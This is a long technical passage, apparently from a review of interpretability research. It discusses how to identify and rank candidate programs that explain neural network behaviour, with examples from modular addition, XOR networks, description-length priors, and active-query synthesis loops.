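In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 together identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, a remainder of 3 after division by 7 narrows the answer to 13 numbers, and only one of them, 10, leaves a remainder of 10 after division by 13.

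Since 59 is prime, it can't be split up like this. But a neuron that works with one circle responds to a group of answers that lie close together on that circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. One group leaves many possible answers, but groups from several circles have only one answer in common. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. They could also usually replace the neurons with fitted sine waves without making the networks less accurate.

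On one view, Clock and Pizza differ only in implementation details. Breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connected points, is likewise the same algorithm whether a program keeps its list of points to visit in a queue or in a linked list.

Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025). They took the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza, and examined the values that enter the feed-forward neurons for a single circle. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed the disc expected from Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that Clock's representation cannot occur under certain assumptions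 about the neurons. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

According to the first paper, Clock and Pizza are real but differ only in detail, whereas according to the second, the supposed Clock networks were never running Clock at that stage. Both claims are compatible with the difference Zhong and colleagues measured between their two networks, whose scores depended on a − b to very different degrees. A program meant to reproduce the scores must include this difference, but one that only describes the general strategy can leave it out.

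Later researchers still use both descriptions. In its review of earlier work, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites Clock and Pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, and also cites the paper that unified them. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) check whether their networks use the alternative that Zhong and colleagues reported, and find that they don't. They also show that networks with the same algorithm can differ in how many neurons carry it out. By their measure, networks trained with one method used about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer, while those trained with a modified version used about 254.

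### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Knowing the algorithm doesn't tell us which neurons carry it out, and even a single network may have several answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

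They searched for explanations in two ways. One was to find a part of the network that performs the task and then interpret it. They listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that agreed with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 labelings per subnetwork, or 45,543 explanations in all.

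The other way was to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be written as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". There are 56 such formulas of limited depth using "and", "or" and "not", and Méloux and colleagues tested two of them on this network. They tried to match each formula's intermediate values to groups of neurons. To check a match by intervention, they ran the network on one input, replaced the activations of the chosen neurons with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas had matches that passed every check, 159 in total, not counting redundant ones.

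When the experiment was repeated with other networks, the median number of explanations rose as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. It rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between a formula and the neurons, and none had exactly one explanation based on a subnetwork.

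A subnetwork that computes XOR on its own need not do so inside the whole network, so the figures for subnetworks are less surprising than they look. Casper raised this objection to explanations obtained by pruning. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because they passed intervention tests in the complete network. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise the researchers added, which leaves few ways to detect an incorrect explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose, but only up to four gates.

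Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working subnetworks in its last layers. Those layers were about as small as the XOR network, so we can infer little from this result about large networks. They accept that their toy networks differ greatly from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

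### Comparing two networks without naming their program

If many programs fit each network, comparing one program per network is a poor way to tell whether two networks work alike. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare networks without writing down a program. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other.

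Nobody can list all those networks, so their procedure, Congruity, generates a sample. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then measures how closely two networks' internal representations match, allowing for a linear change of coordinates. In each round it checks whether the first network is closer to its own variant or to the second network, and then does the same for the second network. If the variant is closer in s of the 2n comparisons made over n rounds, the score is

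1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks share an interpretation, their own variants should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variants are always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. Four of the programs sort the list, and the other two count. Pairs of networks made from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs made from different sorting programs, and 0.01 for pairs made from a sorting program and a counting program.

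Another experiment compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and that models in the Pythia family use another. Average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The smallest Pythia model appeared to share its interpretation with a model more than fifteen times its size, so a program recovered from the small model might also explain the large one.

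Measuring congruity still requires some prior interpretation. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were not involved in the task, and they took this from the earlier studies. If several circuits fit a model equally well, as in the XOR network, the congruity score could depend on which circuit the researchers choose.

The score of 0.43 also raises the question of how similar two programs must be to count as the same. Sun and Toneva argue that equivalence only makes sense at a chosen level of abstraction. All networks that compute the same function are equivalent if we compare only their inputs and outputs, but hardly any are if we include every weight. The rules for matching a program to a network also matter. According to Sun and Toneva, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, the test is uninformative if every possible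 match is allowed.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers tend to assume a network's behaviour has only one correct mechanistic explanation. The assumption is reasonable if an explanation is a claim about what the network actually does. If one program requires a neuron to compute "a or b" and another requires the same neuron to compute "a without b", they can't both be right about that neuron.

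Showing that only one program fits the evidence requires a synthesiser that searches the whole target language, merges programs that differ only in notation, and reports every program and location that passes the tests. If more than one remains, the tests were too weak to distinguish between them. A language model that writes a few candidates cannot show uniqueness, because it may have missed others that would also pass. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, and in their experiments it did not narrow the candidates to one. They see more promise in a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which researchers must account for all of a network's states and justify every component they leave out.

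Even more evidence may not single out one program. Physicists can describe the motion of a planet with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks might be underdetermined in the same way.

Another view is that several explanations can be true at different levels. A network could be using the Pizza algorithm and also, at a more general level, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. On this view, a synthesiser must specify each program's level, meaning the operations the program can use and how its variables correspond to parts of the network. Only programs at the same level are then competing explanations. Ideally, the synthesiser also shows how a detailed program carries out a more general one. This may well be the right way to treat Clock and Pizza,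 but it doesn't resolve the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations even when they kept the level and the question the same.

A third view is that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control. Méloux and colleagues describe a recent dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can work by activating normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation still let people predict and manipulate the model. If prediction or control is the aim, a synthesiser needs to return only one program, along with evidence of how well it predicts the network's outputs and the effects of interventions.

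This is the easiest standard to meet, but it covers only tested uses. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket networks predicted the originals almost perfectly on familiar patterns but failed on new ones. Someone who needs predictions for unfamiliar inputs still has to look for rival programs and find where they disagree. A program can also fail as a guide to controlling the network. If the network computes the same value in two places, the program may correctly describe one of them, yet disabling that one may change nothing.

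## Ranking candidates by length, fit and prior plausibility

When several programs fit the same evidence, a synthesiser needs a rule for ranking them. Many existing rules add a penalty for length to a penalty for errors, so researchers have to decide how much extra length to accept for fewer errors. Penkov and Ramamoorthy, for example, set a penalty of ten points for each level of depth in a program. Measuring both penalties in bits avoids this decision, although the choice of target language still partly determines how much length counts against a program.

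### Bits for the program and bits for its exceptions

Suppose a network answers yes or no, and we have recorded its answers to 100 inputs. We want to send these answers to a colleague who has the inputs but not the network. We could send a program, together with a list of the inputs on which the program is wrong. The length of the whole message is the two-part description length

L(p) + L(D | p)

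where L(p) is the number of bits for the program p, and L(D | p) is the number of bits for its exceptions in the data D. The minimum description length principle is to prefer the program with the smallest total.

If the target language has 16 symbols, each symbol takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. For the exceptions, we first say how many there are, which takes log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, because the number can be anything from 0 to 100. Then we say which inputs they are. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 inputs out of 100, so identifying ten exceptions takes about 44 bits. Our colleague runs the program and reverses its answer on those ten inputs.

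| Message | Program | Number of exceptions | Which inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-symbol program, wrong on 10 inputs | 24 bits | 6.7 bits | 44 bits | 74.7 bits |
| 15-symbol program, always right | 60 bits | 6.7 bits | 0 bits | 66.7 bits |
| All 100 answers, without a program | – | – | – | 100 bits |

The exact program scores eight bits better, although it is more than twice as long. The six-symbol program would have ranked higher under the 90 per cent threshold of Huang and colleagues, which does not penalise the first ten mismatches in a hundred.

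With 1,000 observations and the same error rate, listing the exceptions would take about 464 bits, so a program that avoided them could be much longer and still rank higher. But a single exception among 100 inputs takes less than seven bits to list, so a short program with one mistake will rank above almost any corrected version. That is sensible when the mistake might be noise in the data. A network with fixed weights normally has no such noise, so the exception is part of the network's behaviour that the short program leaves out.

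### The same rule in terms of probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a program after seeing the data as P(p | D) = P(p) P(D | p) / P(D). Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

−log₂ P(p | D) = −log₂ P(p) − log₂ P(D | p) + log₂ P(D)

The last term is the same for every program. If we set the prior P(p) to 2 to the power −L(p), and P(D | p) to 2 to the power −L(D | p), the program with the shortest total description, L(p) + L(D | p), is also the most probable. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so the exact program, whose total is eight bits shorter, is 256 times as probable as its rival.

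Our way of listing exceptions also corresponds to a definite assumption about errors. Suppose a program is wrong at some fixed rate ε, and we consider every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The probability of k particular exceptions among n observations is then

∫₀¹ εᵏ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dε = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. For 10 exceptions among 100 observations, this comes to the same 50.7 bits as in the table.

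*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) argues that Bayesian comparison favours simple models even when the prior does not. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, which leaves less for the one we observe. This effect can penalise a template with adjustable constants, but it can't separate two finished programs that both reproduce every observation. Each gives the data a probability of one, so their ranking depends only on the prior.

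### With and without "max"

A program's length in bits depends on the language. Suppose our 16 symbols include "first", "last", "max", "sort" and a symbol for the input list. "Return the first element" and "return the maximum" then take two symbols each, or eight bits, so they are equally probable before we see any data. If we replace "max" with some other operation, the maximum becomes "sort, then take the last", which takes three symbols, or 12 bits. "Return the first element" is then 16 times as probable as "return the maximum" before we see any data.

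New data can overcome a handicap of this size. Both programs fit the three lists in the earlier example. Suppose the network now returns 2 for [1,2], and that all answers are digits from 1 to 9. "First element" then has one exception among four observations. It takes two bits to specify which observation is the exception and three more to specify which of the eight other digits is correct. This five-bit penalty exceeds the maximum's four-bit handicap, so the maximum leads by one bit. If the network then returns 6 for [4,6], the lead grows to about 5.3 bits, or odds of 40 to 1.

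For programs that always give the same output, such as a scan and a sort, the handicap is permanent.

The invariance theorem, a result from the 1960s, limits how much the language can matter. If K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program in language U that outputs x, then for any two general-purpose languages U and V

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

for every x, where c depends only on U and V. To prove this, we write an interpreter for V in U and put it in front of the V program. The constant c is the length of the interpreter. If x takes a million bits to describe, a thousand bits for an interpreter hardly matter. But the two programs in our example differ by only four bits, and even a compact interpreter is far longer than that, so the theorem allows either of them to come first. It also doesn't cover languages that can express only some programs, such as a list language without loops.

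### Learning the ranking from spreadsheet users

FlashFill, the synthesiser in Excel, originally preferred the smallest and simplest program that fitted the user's examples. Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, showed why this was a poor way to choose. One user wanted to turn "Roger" into "Mr. Roger". The "r" in "Mr." could be a fixed letter or a copy of the last letter of the name, and a program that copied it would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon". FlashFill found more than ten million programs that fitted this one example, counting all the ways to locate the rest of the name.

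A rule that treats short pieces of text as fixed would get "Mr." right. But another user wanted to turn "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", and the rule would treat that "M" as fixed too, turning "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson" instead of "L.Johnson". The rule needs other clues, such as whether the piece is a capital letter and whether the characters next to it are fixed.

Singh and Gulwani combined many such clues into a weighted sum and learned the weights from tasks with five examples each. They counted a program as correct if it fitted all five. Training only had to rank one correct program above all the incorrect ones, because any correct program will do. The learned rule needed about 1.5 examples per task on average, compared with 4.2 for the old rule, a hand-made measure of simplicity. In one test on 123 new tasks, the learned rule got 91 right from a single example, and the old rule got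 none. A better hand-made measure of simplicity might have narrowed the gap.

A learned rule of this kind favours the programs spreadsheet users tend to want, which differ from those that training tends to produce in a neural network. A spreadsheet user would have little reason to want nine minus twice the length of a list, but if that formula gave the right answers on all the training data, training would not penalise a network for computing it.

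To learn a ranking rule for networks, we would need many trained networks whose programs we already know. Compilers such as Tracr can produce any number of networks with known programs, but people wrote those programs, so the rule might again reflect what people like to write.

### Several answers instead of one

Another option is to leave the choice to the reader. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, return a set of programs, each scored for accuracy and for how easy it should be to understand. A program is Pareto-optimal, and belongs in the set, if no other program is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

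The programs are decision diagrams, which resemble flow charts of questions. A constraint solver looks for the diagram with the highest score. A diagram gets points for each sample it gets right, for each node it leaves unused, and for using questions that the reader prefers. After finding one optimal diagram, the procedure looks for others that are more accurate but harder to understand, or easier to understand but less accurate. It continues until no region of scores is left to search.

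One example concerns a module that decides when an aeroplane can trust its camera to keep it in the middle of a runway. (The module is a decision tree, though the other two systems in the paper are neural networks.) Three of the diagrams had these scores:

| Diagram | Accuracy | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Most accurate | 0.94 | 0.71 |

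According to the middle diagram, the camera is reliable in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centre line, and at any time if it starts within half a metre. Most people would probably choose this diagram. A weighted average of the two scores would also rank it first of the three, for any weight on accuracy between about 17 and 82 per cent. Someone who saw only that diagram wouldn't know that four more points of accuracy were available.

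Torfah and colleagues also calculate how many samples are needed for the result to generalise. For a million possible programs, about 340 random samples are enough to keep the error below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, if one of the programs matches the system exactly. Without that assumption, their formula gives about 14,000 samples and guarantees only that the chosen program is nearly as good as the best one available. Their experiments use the assumption, but it looks doubtful for the runway module if even the most accurate diagram is right only 94 per cent of the time.

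A more serious drawback for explaining networks is that the method returns only one program for each pair of accuracy and simplicity scores. If the language includes "max", the programs "first element" and "maximum" are equally short. They are also equally accurate on the three original lists, so the method would return only one of them. The reader would see the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity but not the rival explanation.

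Searching for the complete set is also slow. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) starts with a faster search that may miss some programs, and then guarantees only that each result is optimal among its close neighbours. On the paper's benchmarks, the results closely matched those of methods with the full guarantee.

### Familiar code

A language model that writes candidate programs also implicitly ranks them by how likely it is to write each one. This probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token in the program, and its negative logarithm is a length in bits. In effect, the model is a target language in which familiar code is short. A common ten-line textbook loop may take fewer bits than an unusual one-line formula.

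This prior also limits which programs researchers can compare. Hayes and colleagues generated fewer than 4,000 candidates for their shared library. A program that a language model writes once in a million attempts has about a 0.4 per cent chance of appearing among 4,000. An unfamiliar program could therefore fit a head perfectly and never be scored. A description-length rule, by contrast, would give the program a low prior but could still rank it first if it fitted well enough.

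The prompt can shift these probabilities, since a summary of what an attention head does may make the right program much more likely. But a language model learns from code that people wrote for other people, so its prior is again closer to the programs people want than to those that training produces.

### Networks and simple functions

Shorter programs would be more likely to be correct if training favoured them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how strongly networks favour simple functions. They used networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, so each function is a list of 128 answers, one for each possible input, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. To estimate the prior over these functions, they drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed.

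The complexity of a function, K, was measured as roughly the size of its list of answers after standard compression. The probability that a random network computes a given function was roughly proportional to 2 to the power −K, so it halved with each extra bit of complexity. This has the same form as the prior behind description length. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects nearly cancel. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a fairly simple function as a complicated one, even though there are far more complicated functions.

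Next, they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit those 64, and one picked at random would do no better than chance on the rest. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. Starting from larger random weights weakened the preference for simplicity, and those networks fitted the training data equally well but did worse on the remaining inputs. Multiplying the prior by a term for fit predicted fairly accurately how complex the trained networks' functions would be. The evidence for image classifiers is less direct because they are too large for this calculation, but larger starting weights again led to worse results on new images.

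This supports a preference for simple candidates, but only where "simple" means that the candidate's list of answers compresses well, which isn't the same as having a short program in Python or RASP. Parity has a very short program and a two-state automaton, yet the transformers studied by Adriaensen and Maene and by Huang and colleagues failed to learn it properly. The result also concerns functions rather than mechanisms, since a scan and a sort that produce the same list of answers have the same K.

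### Training as a search for programs

Some researchers go further and argue that deep learning is itself a form of program synthesis. On this hypothesis, training searches for simple programs made of small reusable parts, although it adjusts continuous weights instead of trying one program after another. A favourite example is a small transformer trained on about 30 per cent of the pairs in a modular addition task. It first memorises those pairs and does no better than chance on the others. Much later, it starts to get the others right as a trigonometric algorithm forms in its weights. Both solutions fit the training pairs, so something other than fit must have favoured the algorithm. Another example is the car detectors that researchers have found in image classifiers, which are built from detectors for wheels and windows.

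These cases show that training can find programs with recognisable parts, but not that it usually does. Supporters of the hypothesis admit that such clear examples are rare, but argue that other networks may look messy because researchers are studying them at the wrong level. Similarly, switching off an old games console's transistors one at a time wouldn't reveal much about the programs it runs.

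That is a fair reply, but it makes length less useful as a guide. If the network's program uses unfamiliar operations, it may be short when written in those operations but very long when written in ours. The invariance theorem doesn't help much, because the constant that bounds this difference could be larger than the length of any program we would consider.

### A bag of heuristics

The way language models do arithmetic looks very unlike a short program. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including two Llama models, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced values inside each model with values from other prompts to find the parts that affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the result. Each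 operation needs only about 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers, or about 3,200 in total.

Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, or to answers with a certain remainder. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such rule. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

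A few such rules can single out an answer. The correct answer here is 158. Only six numbers from 150 to 180 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and only three of those are even (158, 168 and 178). Adding a rule about the remainder when divided by 3 would leave only 158.

To test whether the model depends on these rules, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on prompts the rule covered, and by less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off as many neurons from unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from training, the rules were already important in the earliest snapshot that could do arithmetic well, and there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier algorithm.

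Ranking by length would put the wrong mechanism first here. In our 16-symbol language, "subtract the second number from the first" might take 12 bits, while a description of the heuristics would take 32,000 bits even at ten bits per neuron. The subtraction program would also predict most of the model's answers.

The model's mistakes could eventually reverse this ranking. Suppose it gets one subtraction in twenty wrong, and its answers are numbers up to about a thousand. Listing the exceptions takes about 0.8 bits per prompt on average, so after some 40,000 prompts the list would be longer than the heuristics. But the heuristics would rank higher only if they also predicted the model's wrong answers, and nobody has shown that they do. Nikankin and colleagues found that heuristic neurons supported the correct answer only slightly less, on average, on prompts the model got wrong than on prompts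 it got right.

It is also unclear how much the heuristics differ from an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be biased because people defined the types of rule. The models also treat a number such as 226 as one token, which makes the school method of working digit by digit harder to use. Narrowing down an answer by ranges and remainders resembles the approximate Chinese remainder theorem that McCracken and colleagues found in small networks, so a shorter, higher-level description may exist.

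*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for separate digit positions in language models. It lists several rival accounts and concludes that no unified account exists yet. In one account, the model estimates the rough size of the answer and its last digit along different paths. In another, it uses the Clock algorithm. A model might also need more than one program for the same operation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found a small set of attention connections that handles direct arithmetic but fails on word problems and code.

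The most relevant prior would be how often training produces each program for a given network design and task. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task, which allows a rough estimate. Where all ten gave the same program, that program would get most of the prior probability for an eleventh network, but for the copying tasks the prior would have to be spread over several programs. These estimates depend on the extraction method, and training ten large language models to produce such an estimate would be too expensive.

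### Explanatory virtues

Length and fit are only two of the qualities that scientists look for in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose judging explanations of networks by a longer list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. They were responding partly to a case where two research groups published explanations of the same task that seemed valid but contradicted each other.

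Candidate explanations can rank differently under three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. An explanation with one enormous lookup table is parsimonious but not concise.

Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation E has it if no small edit would increase

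log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data. If both terms are in bits, and complexity is the length of the program, this is the two-part description length with a minus sign. But description length looks for the best program of all, whereas an explanation is hard to vary if it is better than its close neighbours. Several rivals can pass this test at once.

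Fruitfulness is how well an explanation predicts data that weren't available when it was proposed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it among the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, along with simplicity and being hard to vary. Another virtue on their list, co-explanation, measures how much better an explanation accounts for the observations together than one by one. A program that reproduces every observation exactly scores zero on co-explanation because all the probabilities are one, and so does a lookup table with the same answers. The choice among programs with a perfect fit therefore rests largely on simplicity and new data.

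Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard these virtues as signs that an explanation is true. Whether simplicity is such a sign for a trained network is partly an empirical question, and the arithmetic results suggest that the answer depends on how we measure simplicity. Their definition of conciseness helps because it measures description length relative to a background theory. If researchers keep finding the same operation in trained networks, as they have with induction heads, they can add it to the target language as a single symbol. This shortens programs that use the operation and brings the ranking closer to what training produces.

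## Tests that separate rival programs

The program that a ranking rule puts first can still be wrong. To check it, researchers need evidence about cases where the rivals predict different results. They can run the network on new inputs or change values inside it. They can also try their methods on networks whose programs they already know, or use a program to prove something about the network's accuracy.

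### Finding an input on which two programs differ

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes a synthesiser that chooses its own inputs. It assembles loop-free programs from a library of components, such as additions and shifts. One use is working out what deliberately obscured malware does, since an analyst can run the code on any input but can't easily read it.

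*Sciduction* (2012) describes the loop:

1. Run the target on one or more random inputs and record the outputs.
2. Ask a constraint solver for a program that agrees with the whole record.
3. Ask the solver for another program that also agrees with the record, and for an input on which the two programs differ.
4. If no such program exists, stop and return the one from step 2. Otherwise, run the target on the new input, add the result to the record and go back to step 2.

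The target's output on the new input can match that of at most one of the two programs, so each pass eliminates at least one of them.

For example, suppose the library contains one addition and one multiplication, and programs have a single input x. These programs can compute only six functions: x, 2x, x², 2x², 4x² and x² + x. If the first random input is 2 and the target returns 4, only 2x and x² fit. They give the same output for 0 but not for 3, so the solver might propose 3. If the target returns 9, only x² is left and the loop ends after two runs.

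The solver can search over programs because the equations include each program's layout. Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, explains that the unknowns are line numbers. The solver assigns a line to each component and to the source of each of its arguments. No two components may share a line, arguments must come from earlier lines, and the program must reproduce the record. If the input is on line 0 and an addition on line 1 takes both its arguments from line 0, the program computes x + x.

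One of the obscured programs in *Sciduction* multiplies a number by 45, using a loop with several flags. In less than half a second, the synthesiser replaced it with two shifts and two additions, which compute 4y + y = 5y and then 8 × 5y + 5y = 45y. The number of queries depends on the function the program computes, not on how obscure its code is. This is encouraging for networks, whose weights are at least as obscure, although the function a network has learned may itself be complicated.

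### One function within the chosen language

The loop ends with a single function, but several programs may compute it. In the example, the unused addition can come before or after the multiplication that gives x². Querying for final answers therefore can't separate a scan from a sort that computes the same function. If the network's scores are also available, querying can sometimes separate two procedures with the same final answers, which is how Zhong and colleagues distinguished Clock from Pizza.

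The function is also unique only within the synthesiser's language. If the target computes 2 to the power x, it returns 4 for 2 and 8 for 3. None of the six functions fits both outputs, so the synthesiser reports a failure. But if the target is a network that returns x² for inputs up to 10 and 100 for anything larger, the loop would still stop at x² after trying 2 and 3. Every remaining program agrees with x², so the loop never tests an input above 10.

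*Sciduction* states that the loop is guaranteed to return a correct program if the library can express the target's function. Otherwise, the loop may report a failure or return a wrong program that fits every recorded output. Nobody knows in advance whether a library is adequate for a trained network, so it makes sense to also test the result on fresh random inputs. If 5 per cent of inputs are above 10, a hundred random inputs will include at least one of them about 99.4 per cent of the time.

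*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) places this loop in a family of methods that also includes L* with its equivalence queries. The loop must end when the set of candidate functions is finite, because it eventually runs out of rivals. If the set is infinite, such as all Python programs, the solver might keep finding new rivals forever.

### Choosing the most informative input

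Any disagreement keeps the loop going, but some inputs eliminate more programs than others. If ten equally plausible programs remain, an input on which nine agree may eliminate only one, while an input that splits them five and five eliminates at least five. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025), which deals with programs that contain neural components, aims to keep the number of rounds low in the worst case.

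Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, also consider how plausible each program is. They sample Python programs from a language model and weight them by the model's probabilities. They group programs into the same class if they agree on all N randomly sampled inputs. In each round, they query the input that they expect will most reduce their uncertainty about which class is right. They stop when one class has more than half the probability.

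If the right class starts with a probability p of at most one half, the number of queries T satisfies

T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/2p)⌋ + 1

where γ is the least information, in bits, that any of the answers is guaranteed to provide. An answer provides at least one bit if the procedure gave it a probability of one half or less. If that holds every time, and p is one in a million, 19 queries are enough.

Chan and Cotterell prove that the procedure stops at the wrong class exactly when some class with a higher prior probability than the correct one fits every answer collected. A language model would presumably give "return the maximum" a far higher probability than "nine minus twice the length", so the procedure might stop at "return the maximum" before trying a list that rules it out.

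If the procedure does find the right class, the error on new inputs is limited. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program f in that class has an error rate of at most

[ln(1/p⁰(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / N

where p⁰(f) is the program's prior probability. For a program with a prior of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 inputs and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 1.7 per cent. The limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the sample.

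Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of hidden Python functions that an agent can query. It improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model that chose its own queries, and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. Control experiments indicated that the gains came from the rule for choosing inputs and the weighting of programs. The language model's poorly calibrated probabilities were the main limit on accuracy.

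Saving queries matters when each one costs money, as with a commercial language model. Someone with the network on their own computer could run it on all 1,000 inputs. Either way, testing on a sample misses any disagreement that occurs only on other inputs. For example, one program might round halves away from zero, while another uses Python's built-in `round`, which rounds them to the nearest even number. The two differ on 2.5, but a sample of random decimals might contain no halves. A constraint solver searches for disagreements among all possible inputs, so it can find such cases if it can handle both programs.

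### Noisy and random outputs

These guarantees assume that every answer is correct. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions to identify the program a user wants, proves that its procedure finds the right program in a finite set, provided the user never makes a mistake. One wrong answer can permanently eliminate the right program. If the target in the earlier example computes x² but returns 6 for the input 3, the loop returns 2x.

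Language models often choose their words at random. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, the chance that 19 in a row are right is about 38 per cent. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would raise that chance to about 98 per cent, if the errors are independent.

Sometimes the randomness is part of the behaviour, as in the rock-paper-scissors games. The candidate programs must then return probabilities, and a single answer is weak evidence about which program is right. If one program plays rock 60 per cent of the time in some situation and another 70 per cent, it takes about 240 samples to tell them apart with a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction.

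In *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees*, Handa and Rinard (2021) replace exact agreement with a loss function that should suit the type of noise. If each output is a string that has lost one character, even the right program disagrees with every example, so counting disagreements is useless. Counting the characters that would have to change still favours the right program, because it is off by only one character each time. In *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data* (2020), Handa reported finding a correct program even when every example was corrupted.

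The 2021 paper also gives conditions on the inputs, the noise and the loss function under which more data makes synthesis increasingly likely to select the correct program. Some combinations of the three make convergence impossible. The analysis assumes that the inputs don't depend on the hidden program, so its guarantee doesn't cover a loop that chooses each input in response to earlier answers. The paper leaves deliberately chosen inputs to future work.

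### Swapping a value between two runs

Researchers have to change something inside the network to tell a scan from a sort. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, the source, and record a value inside it. They then run the network on a second input, the base, overwrite the same value with the recorded one, and let the run finish. They do the same with the program and compare its output with the network's. The value inserted into the network comes from its own run on the source, whereas the replacement test for attention heads inserts a value that a program has computed.

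For a list of three numbers, the scan computes

m₁ = x₁, m₂ = max(m₁, x₂), m₃ = max(m₂, x₃)

and returns m₃. With the base [3,1,2], the running maximum after two elements, m₂, is 3. With the source [9,4,1], it is 9. If we put the 9 into the base run, the last step becomes max(9, 2), and the output changes from 3 to 9.

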